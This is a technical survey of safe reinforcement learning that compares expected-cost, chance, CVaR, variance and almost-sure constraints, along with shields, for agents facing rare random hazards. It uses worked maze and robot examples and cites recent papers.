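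The proof assumes that old information steadily loses its relevance, but information about a hazard that is fixed for the whole episode stays relevant. If an agent incurs a cost, leaves the zone and stays out for longer than its window, it no longer has a record of the cost, even though the hazard is still active. A flag that records whether the agent has incurred a cost would work better than a longer window.

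### Entering in spite of a warning

An agent that can react to a warning won't necessarily do so. In the ten-step example with a budget of 0.5, leaving after the first cost uses only 0.1 of the budget. The agent can raise its reward from 9.1 to 9.5 by staying for four more steps in each bad episode, even though each of those steps is certain to cost 1. This brings its mean cost to exactly 0.5. With a budget of 1, the best policy is to stay for all ten steps even after a warning.

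Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is known to be clear. The budget is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the probability of rocks in tunnel A rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering rises to 8. The optimal policy enters anyway, because the expected cost is 2 when the sensor indicates no rocks, and the average over the two equally likely readings is 5, which is within the budget.

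The policy is mathematically correct because the limit applies only to the average calculated at the start. Ho and colleagues attribute the problem to this feature, not to any particular algorithm. They propose a stricter rule, under which the expected total cost must stay within the budget at every point the agent might reach, given what it knows there. The rover would then have to avoid tunnel A after a bad reading. In the ten-step zone, the agent would have to leave after the first charge even with a budget of 1. Under this rule, the first step counts as 0.1, the cost the agent expected when it took that step, and the next step would add a certain cost of 1, bringing the total to 1.1.

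The stricter rule also prevents an agent from mixing the two paths. In the Guarded Maze at p = 0.2, an agent that has chosen the short path has an expected cost of 5.6, which is too high, and lower-cost episodes on the long path no longer offset it. The agent must therefore always take the long path. However, the rule still limits only an average, so at p = 0.15 the agent may take the short path every time and incur a cost of 20 in 15% of episodes.

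### Rare severe harm and frequent mild harm

The main objection to a limit on mean cost is that a policy can meet it by offsetting rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) describes. The taxi that incurred a cost of 2,500 on one trip in a hundred met its limit this way. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that the multiplier update depends only on the difference between the mean cost and the budget, so it treats a policy that costs 100 in one episode in ten, and nothing in the rest, the same as one that costs 10 every time. Training therefore does not favor the steadier policy, and in their navigation tests the costliest tenth of episodes averaged at least 4.4 times the budget.

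A method described as safe "with high probability" can still have the same problem. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every policy their algorithm uses is within the budget. The probability refers to the randomness of learning and of the models the algorithm samples. They say explicitly that a single run may exceed the budget. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, instead require the agent to stay within its budget in each episode, which they believe describes real applications better.

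Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the expected cost treats infrequent severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They propose a new measure, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each training episode, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide its length by the length of the episode. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a third of the training period, usually keeping only the worst 10% of batches.

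EMCC can distinguish between algorithms with similar average costs. In the hardest version of a simple navigation task, CPO and WCSAC both incurred a cost on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer. The true gap may be wider, because the CPO figure takes the maximum over batches of ten episodes, while each WCSAC batch contained only one.

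For probabilistic hazards, EMCC reflects how long costs persist but not how large they are. In the ten-step zone, per-episode activation produces a run of ten costly steps whenever the hazard is active, while with per-step activation 92% of crossings have no two costly steps in a row. But a guard who demands 20 in a single step counts the same as one who demands 1, so EMCC doesn't fully address the objection that led to it. A low EMCC also doesn't prove that a policy is safe. In a Safety-Gymnasium task with a cost limit of 25, the algorithm with the lowest EMCC late in training, 0.21, ended with a mean cost of 182. EMCC is so far a way to monitor training, and Eckel and colleagues leave its use as a training objective to future work.

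In some applications, though, the average is the right thing to limit. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trips along the short path at p = 0.15 and pays for all the damage. Its total bill will be about 47,000, with a standard deviation of about 640, or 1.4%. The variation between trips hardly affects the company, so a policy that avoided every expensive trip would give up reward for consistency the company doesn't need. Eckel and colleagues give the example of keeping a building comfortably heated, and Ho and colleagues mention limits on a rover's energy use. A cold hour or a wasteful drive does little harm, and better days can make up for it. Ho and colleagues also warn that a limit on the worst case can be far too cautious when the agent is unsure of its surroundings.

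This defence requires the harms to be numerous, independent and small enough to absorb. It fails if one storm activates the hazard for every vehicle on the same day, because the outcomes of the trips then no longer average out. It also fails if the harm can't be compensated, as when a taxi injures a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the thousands of trips without injuries.

### A predicted probability of harm as the cost

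Some methods apply the equivalence argument by penalizing the agent for the predicted probability of harm instead of waiting for harm to occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) does this for simulated robots that must not fall over. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a cost of 0, so the agent ordinarily gets no cost signal until it falls. Zhang and Guo train a classifier to estimate h, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a fall, and subtract λh from the reward at every step.

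Examples of safe behaviour for the classifier are hard to find, because an action that has done no harm so far may still do some later. The algorithm therefore trains the classifier to distinguish state-action pairs from harmful episodes from pairs drawn from all episodes. The ideal output is F = h/(1 + h), where h is the probability of harm, so the algorithm can recover h = F/(1 − F). An output of 0.2, for example, corresponds to a 25% probability of harm. This also works for a random hazard, provided that harmful examples enter the training data as often as they really occur. If they appear more often, the algorithm will overestimate the risk.

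The algorithm also stops a training episode when h exceeds 0.9, before the robot can fall. Zhang and Guo compared it with three other methods on four robots, with three runs each. The algorithm did about as well as the best of them, which relies on a learned model of the robot's movements. It did slightly worse than that method on two robots and better on the other two. The remaining two methods, including the standard Lagrangian one, had many more falls and much lower returns.

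These robots fall because of their own movements, so the risk builds up as they lose their balance. The risk from a crane that starts without warning doesn't build up this way. If each step in the zone has a 10% chance of harm, h exceeds 0.9 only when the agent is on course to spend at least 22 steps there, so early stopping would rarely protect it. The penalty would still discourage entry, but it isn't equivalent to pL, because it leaves out the severity L and counts the same possible accident at every step leading up to it. Twenty steps at h = 0.5 add up to a penalty of 10, although at most one fall can follow. To match pL, the penalty at each step would have to be the probability that the current step triggers the harm, multiplied by the harm's severity.

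Even a perfect substitute works only for a limit on mean cost. On the short path of the Guarded Maze at p = 0.15, it would record a cost of 4.7 in every episode. This would remove the noise that makes the multiplier rise without cause, but also the difference between trips that cost 2 and trips that cost 20. A designer who wants to limit the high-cost trips has to record the costs that actually occurred.

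## Limits on the probability of harm

A designer who worries about the most expensive trips can limit how often they happen. On the short path of the Guarded Maze at p = 0.15, the mean cost of 4.7 is within the budget of 5, yet 15% of crossings cost 20. A *chance constraint* acts on that 15% directly. It requires

P(bad event) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.05. The designer has to choose the event as well as δ, and with a hazard that is active only some of the time, the choice of event can matter more.

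### Which event counts as bad

A limit on the probability of harm can apply to harm at a given step, any harm during the episode, or a total cost above d. In the ten-step zone with per-step activation, p = 0.1 and L = 1, each step has a 10% chance of causing harm. The whole crossing has a 65% chance of causing some harm and a 7% chance of a total cost above 2. If δ is 0.1, the crossing satisfies a per-step limit and a limit on totals above 2, but far exceeds a limit on any harm. Per-step limits are especially weak in long episodes. For example, a risk of 0.001 per step leads to harm in 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

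Much of the literature limits the probability of entering unsafe states. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the agent stays inside a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. If the designer marks the whole building site as unsafe, every entry counts as a failure, regardless of the trigger probability p. To limit harm rather than entry, the designer has to mark as unsafe only the states in which the crane has hit the taxi.

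### How many visits a limit allows

As in the ten-step zone, n independent visits are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(any harm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each visit to a hazardous state independently triggers harm with probability p, the probability of harm within n visits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below δ requires n ≤ ln(1 − δ)/ln(1 − p). With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 51.3, so the agent may make 51 visits. The risk is then 4.97%, and a 52nd visit would raise it to 5.07%.

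A simpler rule is that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances, so P(any harm) ≤ np. This permits 50 visits in the same example. The bound is close when np is small and poor otherwise. For ten independent visits at p = 0.1, it gives 100%, while the true figure is 65%. But it holds even if the visits aren't independent, and it also covers an agent whose number of visits varies, with n replaced by the average number.

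With per-episode activation, the probability of any harm in an episode is p whether the agent visits the zone once or many times. A limit of δ on that probability therefore doesn't restrict time in the zone if p is at most δ, but rules out even one visit per episode if p is above δ.

### The Guarded Maze with δ = 0.05

On the short path, the total exceeds 5 exactly when the guard is there, so an agent may take this path every time only if p is at most 5%. If p is higher, the agent can still take the short path in some episodes, because a chance constraint, like a limit on the mean, applies to the policy as a whole. If it does so in a fraction q of episodes, the constraint requires qp ≤ 0.05.

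| Activation probability p | Share on the short path, mean cost at most 5 | Share on the short path, P(cost above 5) at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.20 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 5% |

The chance constraint looks stricter than a limit on the mean in every row where the two differ, but this depends on the size of the guard's demand. The short path has a fixed cost of 2, so any demand above 3 exceeds the budget, and the chance constraint treats a demand of 4 the same as a demand of 4 million. At p = 0.04, a demand of 1,000 raises the mean cost of the short path to 42, more than eight times the budget. A limit on the mean would then prevent the agent from taking the short path on every trip, but the chance constraint would still allow it.

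This insensitivity to severity is the main objection to chance constraints for hazards that are rare but severe. It also affects behaviour within an episode, because once the total cost has passed d, further harm makes no difference to the constraint. In the ten-step zone with per-episode activation and p = δ = 0.1, an agent under a limit on the probability of any harm may stay for all ten steps, even though it knows after the first cost that every remaining step will do harm.

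A threshold is the right model for some harms, such as damage to a machine that breaks at the third knock. When severity matters, the designer can combine several limits, for example by allowing total harm above 5 in at most 5% of episodes and above 100 in at most 0.01%. A single chance constraint, which keeps the probability that total harm exceeds d to at most δ, is equivalent to requiring the value at risk for a tail of size δ to be at most d. Some algorithms enforce this constraint through Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the total. Neither the constraint nor the Cantelli version measures how far the worst episodes exceed d.

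### Charging a failure once

A chance constraint and an expected-cost constraint are equivalent when the environment assigns a cost of 1 to the first failure and 0 to every other step. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its mean equals the probability of failure, and limiting the mean to δ limits that probability to δ.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses an environment in which failure is counted only once. An agent that fails passes through a state with a cost of 1, then stays forever in another with no cost. If failure doesn't end the episode, the state can instead include a flag that records whether harm has already occurred, so that only the first harm incurs the cost. To limit the probability that the total cost exceeds d, the state has to include the total so far, and the constraint assigns a cost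 of 1 to the step that takes this total past d. Any CMDP algorithm, including the Lagrangian method, can then handle the constraint.

Most algorithms discount later costs, which loosens the limit on later failures. Wagener and colleagues accordingly define their constraint as a weighted average over episode lengths. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts only about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so a discounted budget of 0.05 permits a failure probability of nearly 14% at that step. Failures also provide a very sparse signal in practice. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes produces no failures in 36% of batches of 20 episodes.

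### Limiting unsafe time instead

A denser signal counts every unsafe step, so the limit applies to the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Chen and colleagues prove how this limit relates to a limit δ on the share of episodes with any failure. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05. Averaging at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode is enough to keep the share of episodes with a failure at or below 5%. Averaging at most 50 is necessary, because if no more than 5% of episodes contain a failure, the average can't exceed 5% of 1,000. The two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000 here and coincide only at δ = 0.

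A limit on average unsafe time can misjudge policies that fall between the strict and loose limits. A policy that spends ten steps in danger in 5% of episodes satisfies the chance constraint, but its average of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode is ten times the strict limit. The loose limit, meanwhile, accepts a policy that spends 50 steps in danger in every episode. The strict limit works best when failures are brief and isolated. It is most needlessly restrictive when one activation causes a long run of harm, as with per-episode activation.

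Chen and colleagues also bound the reward lost by enforcing the strict limit. If the policy class can represent any behaviour, the loss for episodes with steps numbered from 0 to T is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict problem. The loss is small when safety is easy to achieve, because λ is then small. But λ depends on δ, so reducing δ doesn't shrink the bound in proportion.

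The same group derived a formula for the gradient of the whole-episode probability, which allows training directly on the chance constraint. However, *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) explains that estimates of this gradient are very noisy in long episodes, because each one depends on the entire episode. The paper's compromise is to reward the agent at each step that completes an unbroken run of N + 1 safe steps. This rewards every safe step when N = 0 and only a wholly safe episode when N is at its maximum.

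Their theorem guarantees safety for every N if the expected number of spoilt runs is at most δ. For intermediate N, this can be stricter than counting single steps, since one unsafe step in mid-episode spoils N + 1 overlapping runs. With runs of ten steps and δ = 0.05, the probability of such a failure can be at most 0.5%. Their algorithm avoids this problem by using the runs only to shape the reward and adjusting the multiplier according to whether whole episodes were safe. In simulations with balls and cars, they report that a suitable N gives a better balance of return and safety than either extreme.

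### From theory to a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same sparsity when they trained real robots. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, computes an ordinary PPO update and checks it against a condition built from the estimated cost and its gradient. If the update fails, the algorithm looks for the closest one that passes. The theory covers chance constraints directly, but training on the whole-episode indicator tended to stall, so for the experiments they switched to the strict limit on unsafe steps, with δ = 0.1 for a Unitree G1 humanoid and 0.05 for a small Crazyflie drone. They also gave the agent more credit for safe states that were further from danger.

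The simulated humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in episodes of 500 steps. When walking, for instance, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high and its roll and pitch within set angles. RSGF-RL violated these limits in far fewer episodes than ordinary PPO and eventually earned similar rewards. On squatting, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian and performed similarly, and it was safer and performed better than constrained policy optimisation, another standard method. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied from task to task.

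The drone flew between targets in an arena where some obstacles moved at random and others headed straight for it. In simulation, it kept its violation rate low throughout training. Both robots' policies then ran on real hardware without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that approached it and stayed inside the arena.

These results support the method as engineering more than they support the stated values of δ. With a discount factor γ below 1, Mestres and colleagues prove only that the failure probability is at most δκ, where

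κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, κ is about 30, so for δ = 0.1 the bound on the failure probability is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees are loose and that the experiments don't meet some of the assumptions. Testing could provide a useful bound, but it takes 59 consecutive flights without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%.

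### Failures that save effort

A chance constraint permits a certain share of failures, and an agent may exploit that allowance. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show this for a simulated delivery robot that must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle, while using as little effort as possible to move. Under the standard solution, the robot gives up on about four trips in ten, staying near its starting point and using almost no effort. On the rest it takes a long, safe route. Allowing more failures makes the robot give up more often but doesn't reduce the effort needed for the successful trips.

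Their remedy is to minimise the effort of successful trips only. The owner of a crashed quadcopter does not care how much battery it used, so there is no reason to reward the controller for saving battery on a failed trip. Simply ignoring failed trips would create a new loophole, however, because the robot could remove a high-effort trip from the average by crashing. Schmid and colleagues close this loophole by adding the effort so far to the state and letting the controller decide at the end of each trip whether to count it. Only counted trips contribute to the average effort, and only counted successes contribute to the required 60%. Because the controller can leave out a high-effort success, it gains nothing by turning it into a failure.

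The table gives the average effort in four layouts, from 1,000 simulated trips for each policy.

| Layout | Failed trips, standard | Failed trips, revised | Successful trips, standard | Successful trips, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

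Under the revised objective, failures are accidents during risky manoeuvres, and taking these risks lowers the cost of successful trips, by 24% in the last layout. These policies came from dynamic programming on a grid, which is exact apart from rounding. A reinforcement learner given the same objective did worse in three of the four layouts and never found the shortcut through the slit.

Whether an agent can gain by deliberately triggering a probabilistic hazard depends on the reward. Wagener and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and that they stop after a failure, so failing can't increase the total reward. The Guarded Maze instead deducts a point per step and gives 16 for reaching the goal. If meeting the guard ended the episode, an agent more than 16 steps from the goal would lose fewer points by getting caught at once. With δ = 0.05, it could use its permitted 5% of failures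 on those episodes. The remedy also has limits, since Schmid and colleagues accept the ordinary trade-off where violations are reversible, such as a room that is a few degrees too warm.

### Reaching the goal as part of the requirement

The delivery robot's task is a *reach-avoid* problem, in which the agent has to reach a target before it enters any unsafe state. Standing still satisfies a limit on harm but fails a reach-avoid requirement, because the robot never reaches the target. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents to meet such a requirement at the lowest running cost. They learn a value V for each state, which is −M at the target and M in an unsafe state. In all other states, V is the discounted average of its values over next states, capped by a function that rises away from the target. They prove that whenever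 V is negative, the probability of success is at least −V/M, and they call this bound a certificate.

Discounting makes the certificate underestimate the chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is certain to reach the target after 100 steps gets a certificate of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount over successful episodes. Training uses this corrected figure, which is no longer a guaranteed bound. It can still be too low, because V counts a failure as M rather than zero. If the agent is one step from the target and a hazard strikes with probability 0.15, the true chance of success is 0.85 but the corrected figure is 0.70.

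In tests with 10% noise in the actions, the method reached the target safely in 94% of episodes with a simulated hopping robot and 80% with a running one. A simpler version, in which the agent receives a signal only at the target, did so in 32% and 44%. In the hopping task, the robot barely moved when the required probability of success was set to zero. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it usually succeeded at moderate cost, and from 0.8 upwards the cost rose steeply for little further gain. The robot's movements were random in these tests, but whether a hazard was active was not.

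### Limits that must always hold

An *almost-sure constraint* sets δ to zero, so the total cost must be at most d with probability one. Whether a path is allowed then depends only on how large the cost can be, not on the activation probability. On the short path, a guard who appears once in a billion trips is as unacceptable as one who is always there, because either can bring the total to 20. The agent could take the path at any p if the guard demanded at most 3, but could never take it if the demand had no upper limit, as in the original Guarded Maze.

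If δ, the maximum allowed probability of harm, is zero, a taxi can never leave the depot, because every road carries some risk of a serious accident. In practice, the modeller leaves out risks that seem too small to count, and the limit forbids any action that carries one of the remaining risks. The modeller therefore decides which probabilities are acceptable when building the model, instead of when choosing δ.

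For a hazard with a moderate, fixed severity, the constraint is less restrictive than it looks if the agent tracks its accumulated cost. In the ten-step zone with per-step activation, L = 1 and a budget of 2, an agent that must fix its plan in advance can stay for only two steps, in case the hazard is active on both. If the agent can instead track its cost and leave once it has incurred two costs, it can stay for about 9.2 of the ten steps on average, and its total cost never exceeds 2.

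Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state, starting from z = d and subtracting each cost as it occurs. The agent receives the ordinary reward while z is at least zero, and a large penalty M at every step once z is negative. Any standard algorithm can train on this modified problem, without a separate constraint or a multiplier. The agent learns to choose its actions based on z. Entering the hazard is safe if z is at least L, the cost of one activation. Otherwise, an activation would make z negative and trigger the penalty, so the agent should stay out. In the Guarded Maze, the agent starts with a budget of 5, and the fixed cost of the short path would leave 3. An activation there costs 18, so the agent takes the long path.

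With a finite penalty, however, p matters again. An agent with too little budget left still gains by entering if the extra reward exceeds roughly p times the total penalty that would follow. With p = 0.001 and a total penalty of 1,000, an extra reward above about 1 is enough. The guarantee is almost sure only as the penalty grows without limit. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Sauté RL also became much too cautious because every step had a cost.

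### Certifying the probability from a remaining budget

The remaining budget is also useful when δ is above zero. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use it to calculate the probability that a policy will exceed its budget. Let q(b, k) be this probability for an agent with b units left and k more steps to spend in the ten-step zone. With per-step activation,

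q(b, k) = p × q(b − 1, k − 1) + (1 − p) × q(b, k − 1),

where q is 1 once b is negative, and 0 if no steps remain and b is not negative. At p = 0.1, an agent with nothing left and one step to go has a risk of 0.1. With two steps to go the risk is 0.19 if b = 0, and 0.01 if b = 1. Continuing to b = 2 and k = 10 gives the 7% chance of a total above 2. If costs aren't whole numbers, Lu and Yi round the budget down and the costs up, so that the result never understates the risk.

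A learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. For each state and action, Lu and Yi construct a set of distributions that fit the samples. They use the worst one at every step of the calculation to get an upper bound on the risk, which they call a certificate. Because the sets don't depend on the policy, they can certify every candidate policy at once from one batch of samples. The sets also include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes that never appeared in the samples. With 100 state-action pairs, two possible outcomes each and 90% confidence overall, a set based on 1,000 samples without an activation still includes hazard probabilities of up to about 1.4%.

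The number of samples needed grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the gap between δ and the risk of the comparison policy. Halving this gap quadruples that part of the requirement. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better. Their result assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, which may take a lot of computation.

The certificate method was tested on a battery in the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a power grid. The constraint allowed the total overload on the lines to exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. The comparison method used Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative cost exceeds d with probability at most its mean divided by d. Keeping the mean overload below 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 therefore satisfies the constraint. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the certificate method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The Markov method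 found no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with unlimited data its return would stay about 0.2% lower.

That gap is small, but it can be much larger elsewhere. In the Guarded Maze with δ = 0.05, the Markov method would require a mean cost of at most 0.25. The long path fails this test even though it always costs 4 and so never exceeds the budget of 5.

### Shields

All the methods so far change what the agent learns, whereas a *shield* restricts the actions the agent can take, so a shield can also keep the agent safe during training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) constructs a shield for cases where the designer knows the safety dynamics, meaning the probabilities that determine whether the agent reaches an unsafe state, even if the rewards are unknown.

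The method first calculates each state's minimum risk, which is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state under any policy. Standard iteration approaches this value from below and might understate it, so the method uses algorithms that give an upper bound. It then extends the state with a *safety level*, the probability of failure the agent is still allowed, which starts at δ. With each action, the agent also assigns a safety level to every possible next state. The average of these levels can't exceed the current one, and no state can receive a level below its minimum risk.

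Suppose δ is 0.05 and each entry into the zone causes a failure with probability 0.02. A failed state has a risk of 1, so the risk x allowed after a safe first entry must satisfy 0.02 × 1 + 0.98x ≤ 0.05, which makes x at most about 0.031. A safe second entry lowers this limit to about 0.011. Entering a third time with certainty would require a limit of at least 0.02, so the shield only allows the agent to enter with a probability of up to 54%. Two certain entries carry a combined risk of 3.96%, and a third would raise it to 5.88%, above the 5% limit.

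Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy choosing its actions from the state and safety level keeps the probability of harm within δ, both during and after training. They also prove that the best such policy earns close to the maximum reward possible under this constraint. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used. If the true risk per entry were 0.04, the same two entries would carry a total risk of 7.8%.

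SAILR, an algorithm by Wagener and colleagues, needs less prior knowledge. It requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state and an estimate of how much riskier each action is than following that policy. When the learner proposes an action that is too risky, the backup policy takes over, and the learner receives a penalty as if the episode had ended. If training succeeds, the final policy is about as safe as the backup, even without the intervention mechanism. In the Guarded Maze, always taking the long path would be a suitable backup, since it never exceeds the budget. But if the intervention rule blocked the short path altogether, the agent would earn less than the best policy under δ = 0.05, which takes that path on a third of its trips when p = 0.15.

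## Limits on spread and on the worst episodes

A chance constraint limits how often an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. To control severity, a designer can instead limit the spread of the total cost, usually measured by its variance, or the average cost of the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### The measures for a single hazard

Suppose the environment draws a hazard once per episode, so that the episode costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise. As for a single step in the zone, the mean cost is pL and the variance is p(1 − p)L². The value at risk (VaR) and the CVaR also depend on the tail size α:

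- VaR = 0 if p ≤ α, and L if p > α.
- CVaR = L × min(1, p/α).

The VaR is the lowest cost level that no more than a fraction α of episodes exceed, so it jumps from 0 to L as p passes α. The CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and it rises gradually. When p is below α, the hazard is active in a fraction p/α of those episodes and the rest have zero cost, so the CVaR is pL/α. Once p reaches α, the hazard is active in all of them and the CVaR is L.

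The hazards in this table all have a mean cost of 1, so an expected-cost constraint doesn't distinguish between them. The tail size is 5%.

| p | L | Variance | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 0 | 20 |

With the mean fixed at m, the variance is m²(1/p − 1), so it keeps growing as the hazard gets rarer and more severe. The VaR drops to zero once p is 5% or less, however large L is. The CVaR rises at first and then stays at 20, because for any hazard rarer than α it equals the mean divided by α. For such hazards, limiting the CVaR to d is the same as limiting the mean to αd. This is twenty times stricter here than limiting the mean to d, but it still does not distinguish a cost of 100 in one episode in a hundred from a cost of 1,000 in one in a thousand. A designer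 who wants to separate those two needs a smaller α, such as 0.001, which gives CVaRs of 100 and 1,000.

### Penalising spread

A designer can discourage spread by subtracting a multiple of the cost's variance from the objective, or by requiring the mean cost plus some number of standard deviations to stay within the budget. Severity L then counts for more than it does in the mean, because the variance depends on L².

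The usual objection to variance is that it treats lucky and unlucky deviations alike. Suppose one road always charges a toll of 4, and another charges 4 on 85% of trips and nothing on the rest. The second road never costs more than the first and averages 3.4, but its toll has a variance of 2.04. An agent that minimises the mean plus 0.3 times the variance scores the first road at 4 and the second at 4.01, so it chooses the first road.

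For a single hazard, the rarer it is, the less a variance penalty falls on episodes with below-average harm. If the hazard is active with probability p, the episodes in which it is active contribute a share 1 − p of the variance. At p = 0.15 that share is 85%, so the penalty falls mainly on harm. The problem is serious when the hazard is frequent. Variance peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 1, so an agent could reduce it by making harm certain. A limit on variance therefore needs to be combined with a limit on mean harm.

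### The Guarded Maze under four limits

On the short path at p = 0.15, the cost has a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of about 6.4. With α = 0.05, the CVaR is

2 + 18 × min(1, 0.15/0.05) = 20.

The guard is present in all of the worst 5% of crossings, so their average cost is four times the budget of 5. An agent under a CVaR limit therefore can't take the short path every time, even though the path's mean cost is within the budget.

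The table gives the highest activation probability at which each limit lets the agent always take the short path.

| Limit, with a budget of 5 | Condition on the short path | Largest p |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 + 18p ≤ 5 | 16.7% |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.05 | p ≤ 0.05 | 5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 2 + 360p ≤ 5 | 0.83% |
| Almost-sure constraint | No chance of a cost of 20 | 0 |

The third condition applies when p is below α, where the CVaR is 2 + 18p/0.05. Unlike the chance constraint, the CVaR depends on how much the guard demands. If the demand rose from 18 to 180, the CVaR limit would allow the short path only up to p = 0.083%.

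A CVaR limit on the policy as a whole still permits some gambling. Suppose the agent takes the short path in a fraction q of episodes at p = 0.15. It then meets the guard in 0.15q of all episodes. For small q, the worst 5% consist of those episodes and of trips on the long path, which cost 4, so the CVaR is

(0.15q × 20 + (0.05 − 0.15q) × 4) / 0.05 = 4 + 48q.

This reaches the budget at q = 1/48, so the agent may take the short path about once in 48 episodes and would incur a cost of 20 about once in 320. A chance constraint with δ = 0.05 allowed the short path in a third of episodes, and the mean limit allowed it in all of them. As under the mean limit, long-path episodes offset the high-cost ones, but here only long-path episodes within the worst 5% count. If the long path cost exactly 5, they could offset nothing and q would be zero.

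### Bounding the tail with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the variance to enforce a chance constraint. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality. For a total cost C with mean μ and variance σ², and a budget d above the mean,

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Canary requires the right-hand side to be at most δ, which means (1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)². With δ = 0.05, the mean must be at least 4.36 standard deviations below the budget. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR limit with α = δ, and any policy that meets that limit also meets the chance constraint.

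The bound can be very loose. On the short path at p = 0.15, the variance is 41.3 and the mean is only 0.3 below the budget, so the bound is 41.3/(41.3 + 0.09), or about 0.998, while the true probability is 0.15. The bound has to cover every distribution with the same mean and variance, including those with negative costs. The worst of them puts 99.8% of episodes at a cost of 5 and the rest at −133. Markov's inequality uses the fact that costs are never negative and gives a bound of 4.7/5 = 0.94.

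Cantelli's inequality works much better when the threshold is far above the mean. Its bound on the probability of a cost of at least 20 is exactly 0.15 on the same path. But with the budget at 5 and δ = 0.05, Canary's condition lets the agent take the short path every time only if p is at most about 0.0014, a sixth of the CVaR threshold. At p = 0.15, it would let the agent take that path about once in 800 episodes.

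To apply the condition, the algorithm must learn the averages of both C and C². Canary adds the running total y to the state and gives each step, alongside its cost c, a second cost of c² + 2yc. These second costs add up to the square of the total cost, so an ordinary cost critic can estimate the average of C². For example, if a crossing has a fixed cost of 2 and then a cost of 18 for the guard, the second costs are 4 and 324 + 72 = 396, which sum to 20² = 400.

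The argument for such a strict condition is that it is easier to estimate. An algorithm that counts violations learns only from episodes that exceed the budget, and one that estimates the CVaR learns only from the worst fraction α of episodes. Tangri and Calliess prove, under some regularity assumptions, that the relative noise in these two estimates grows without limit as the permitted tail shrinks, whereas the noise in Canary's estimate depends on the share of episodes with any cost at all. This helps when most episodes have informative costs, such as energy use, but not when the environment is harmless apart from a rare hazard, because then only episodes in which the hazard was active have any cost.

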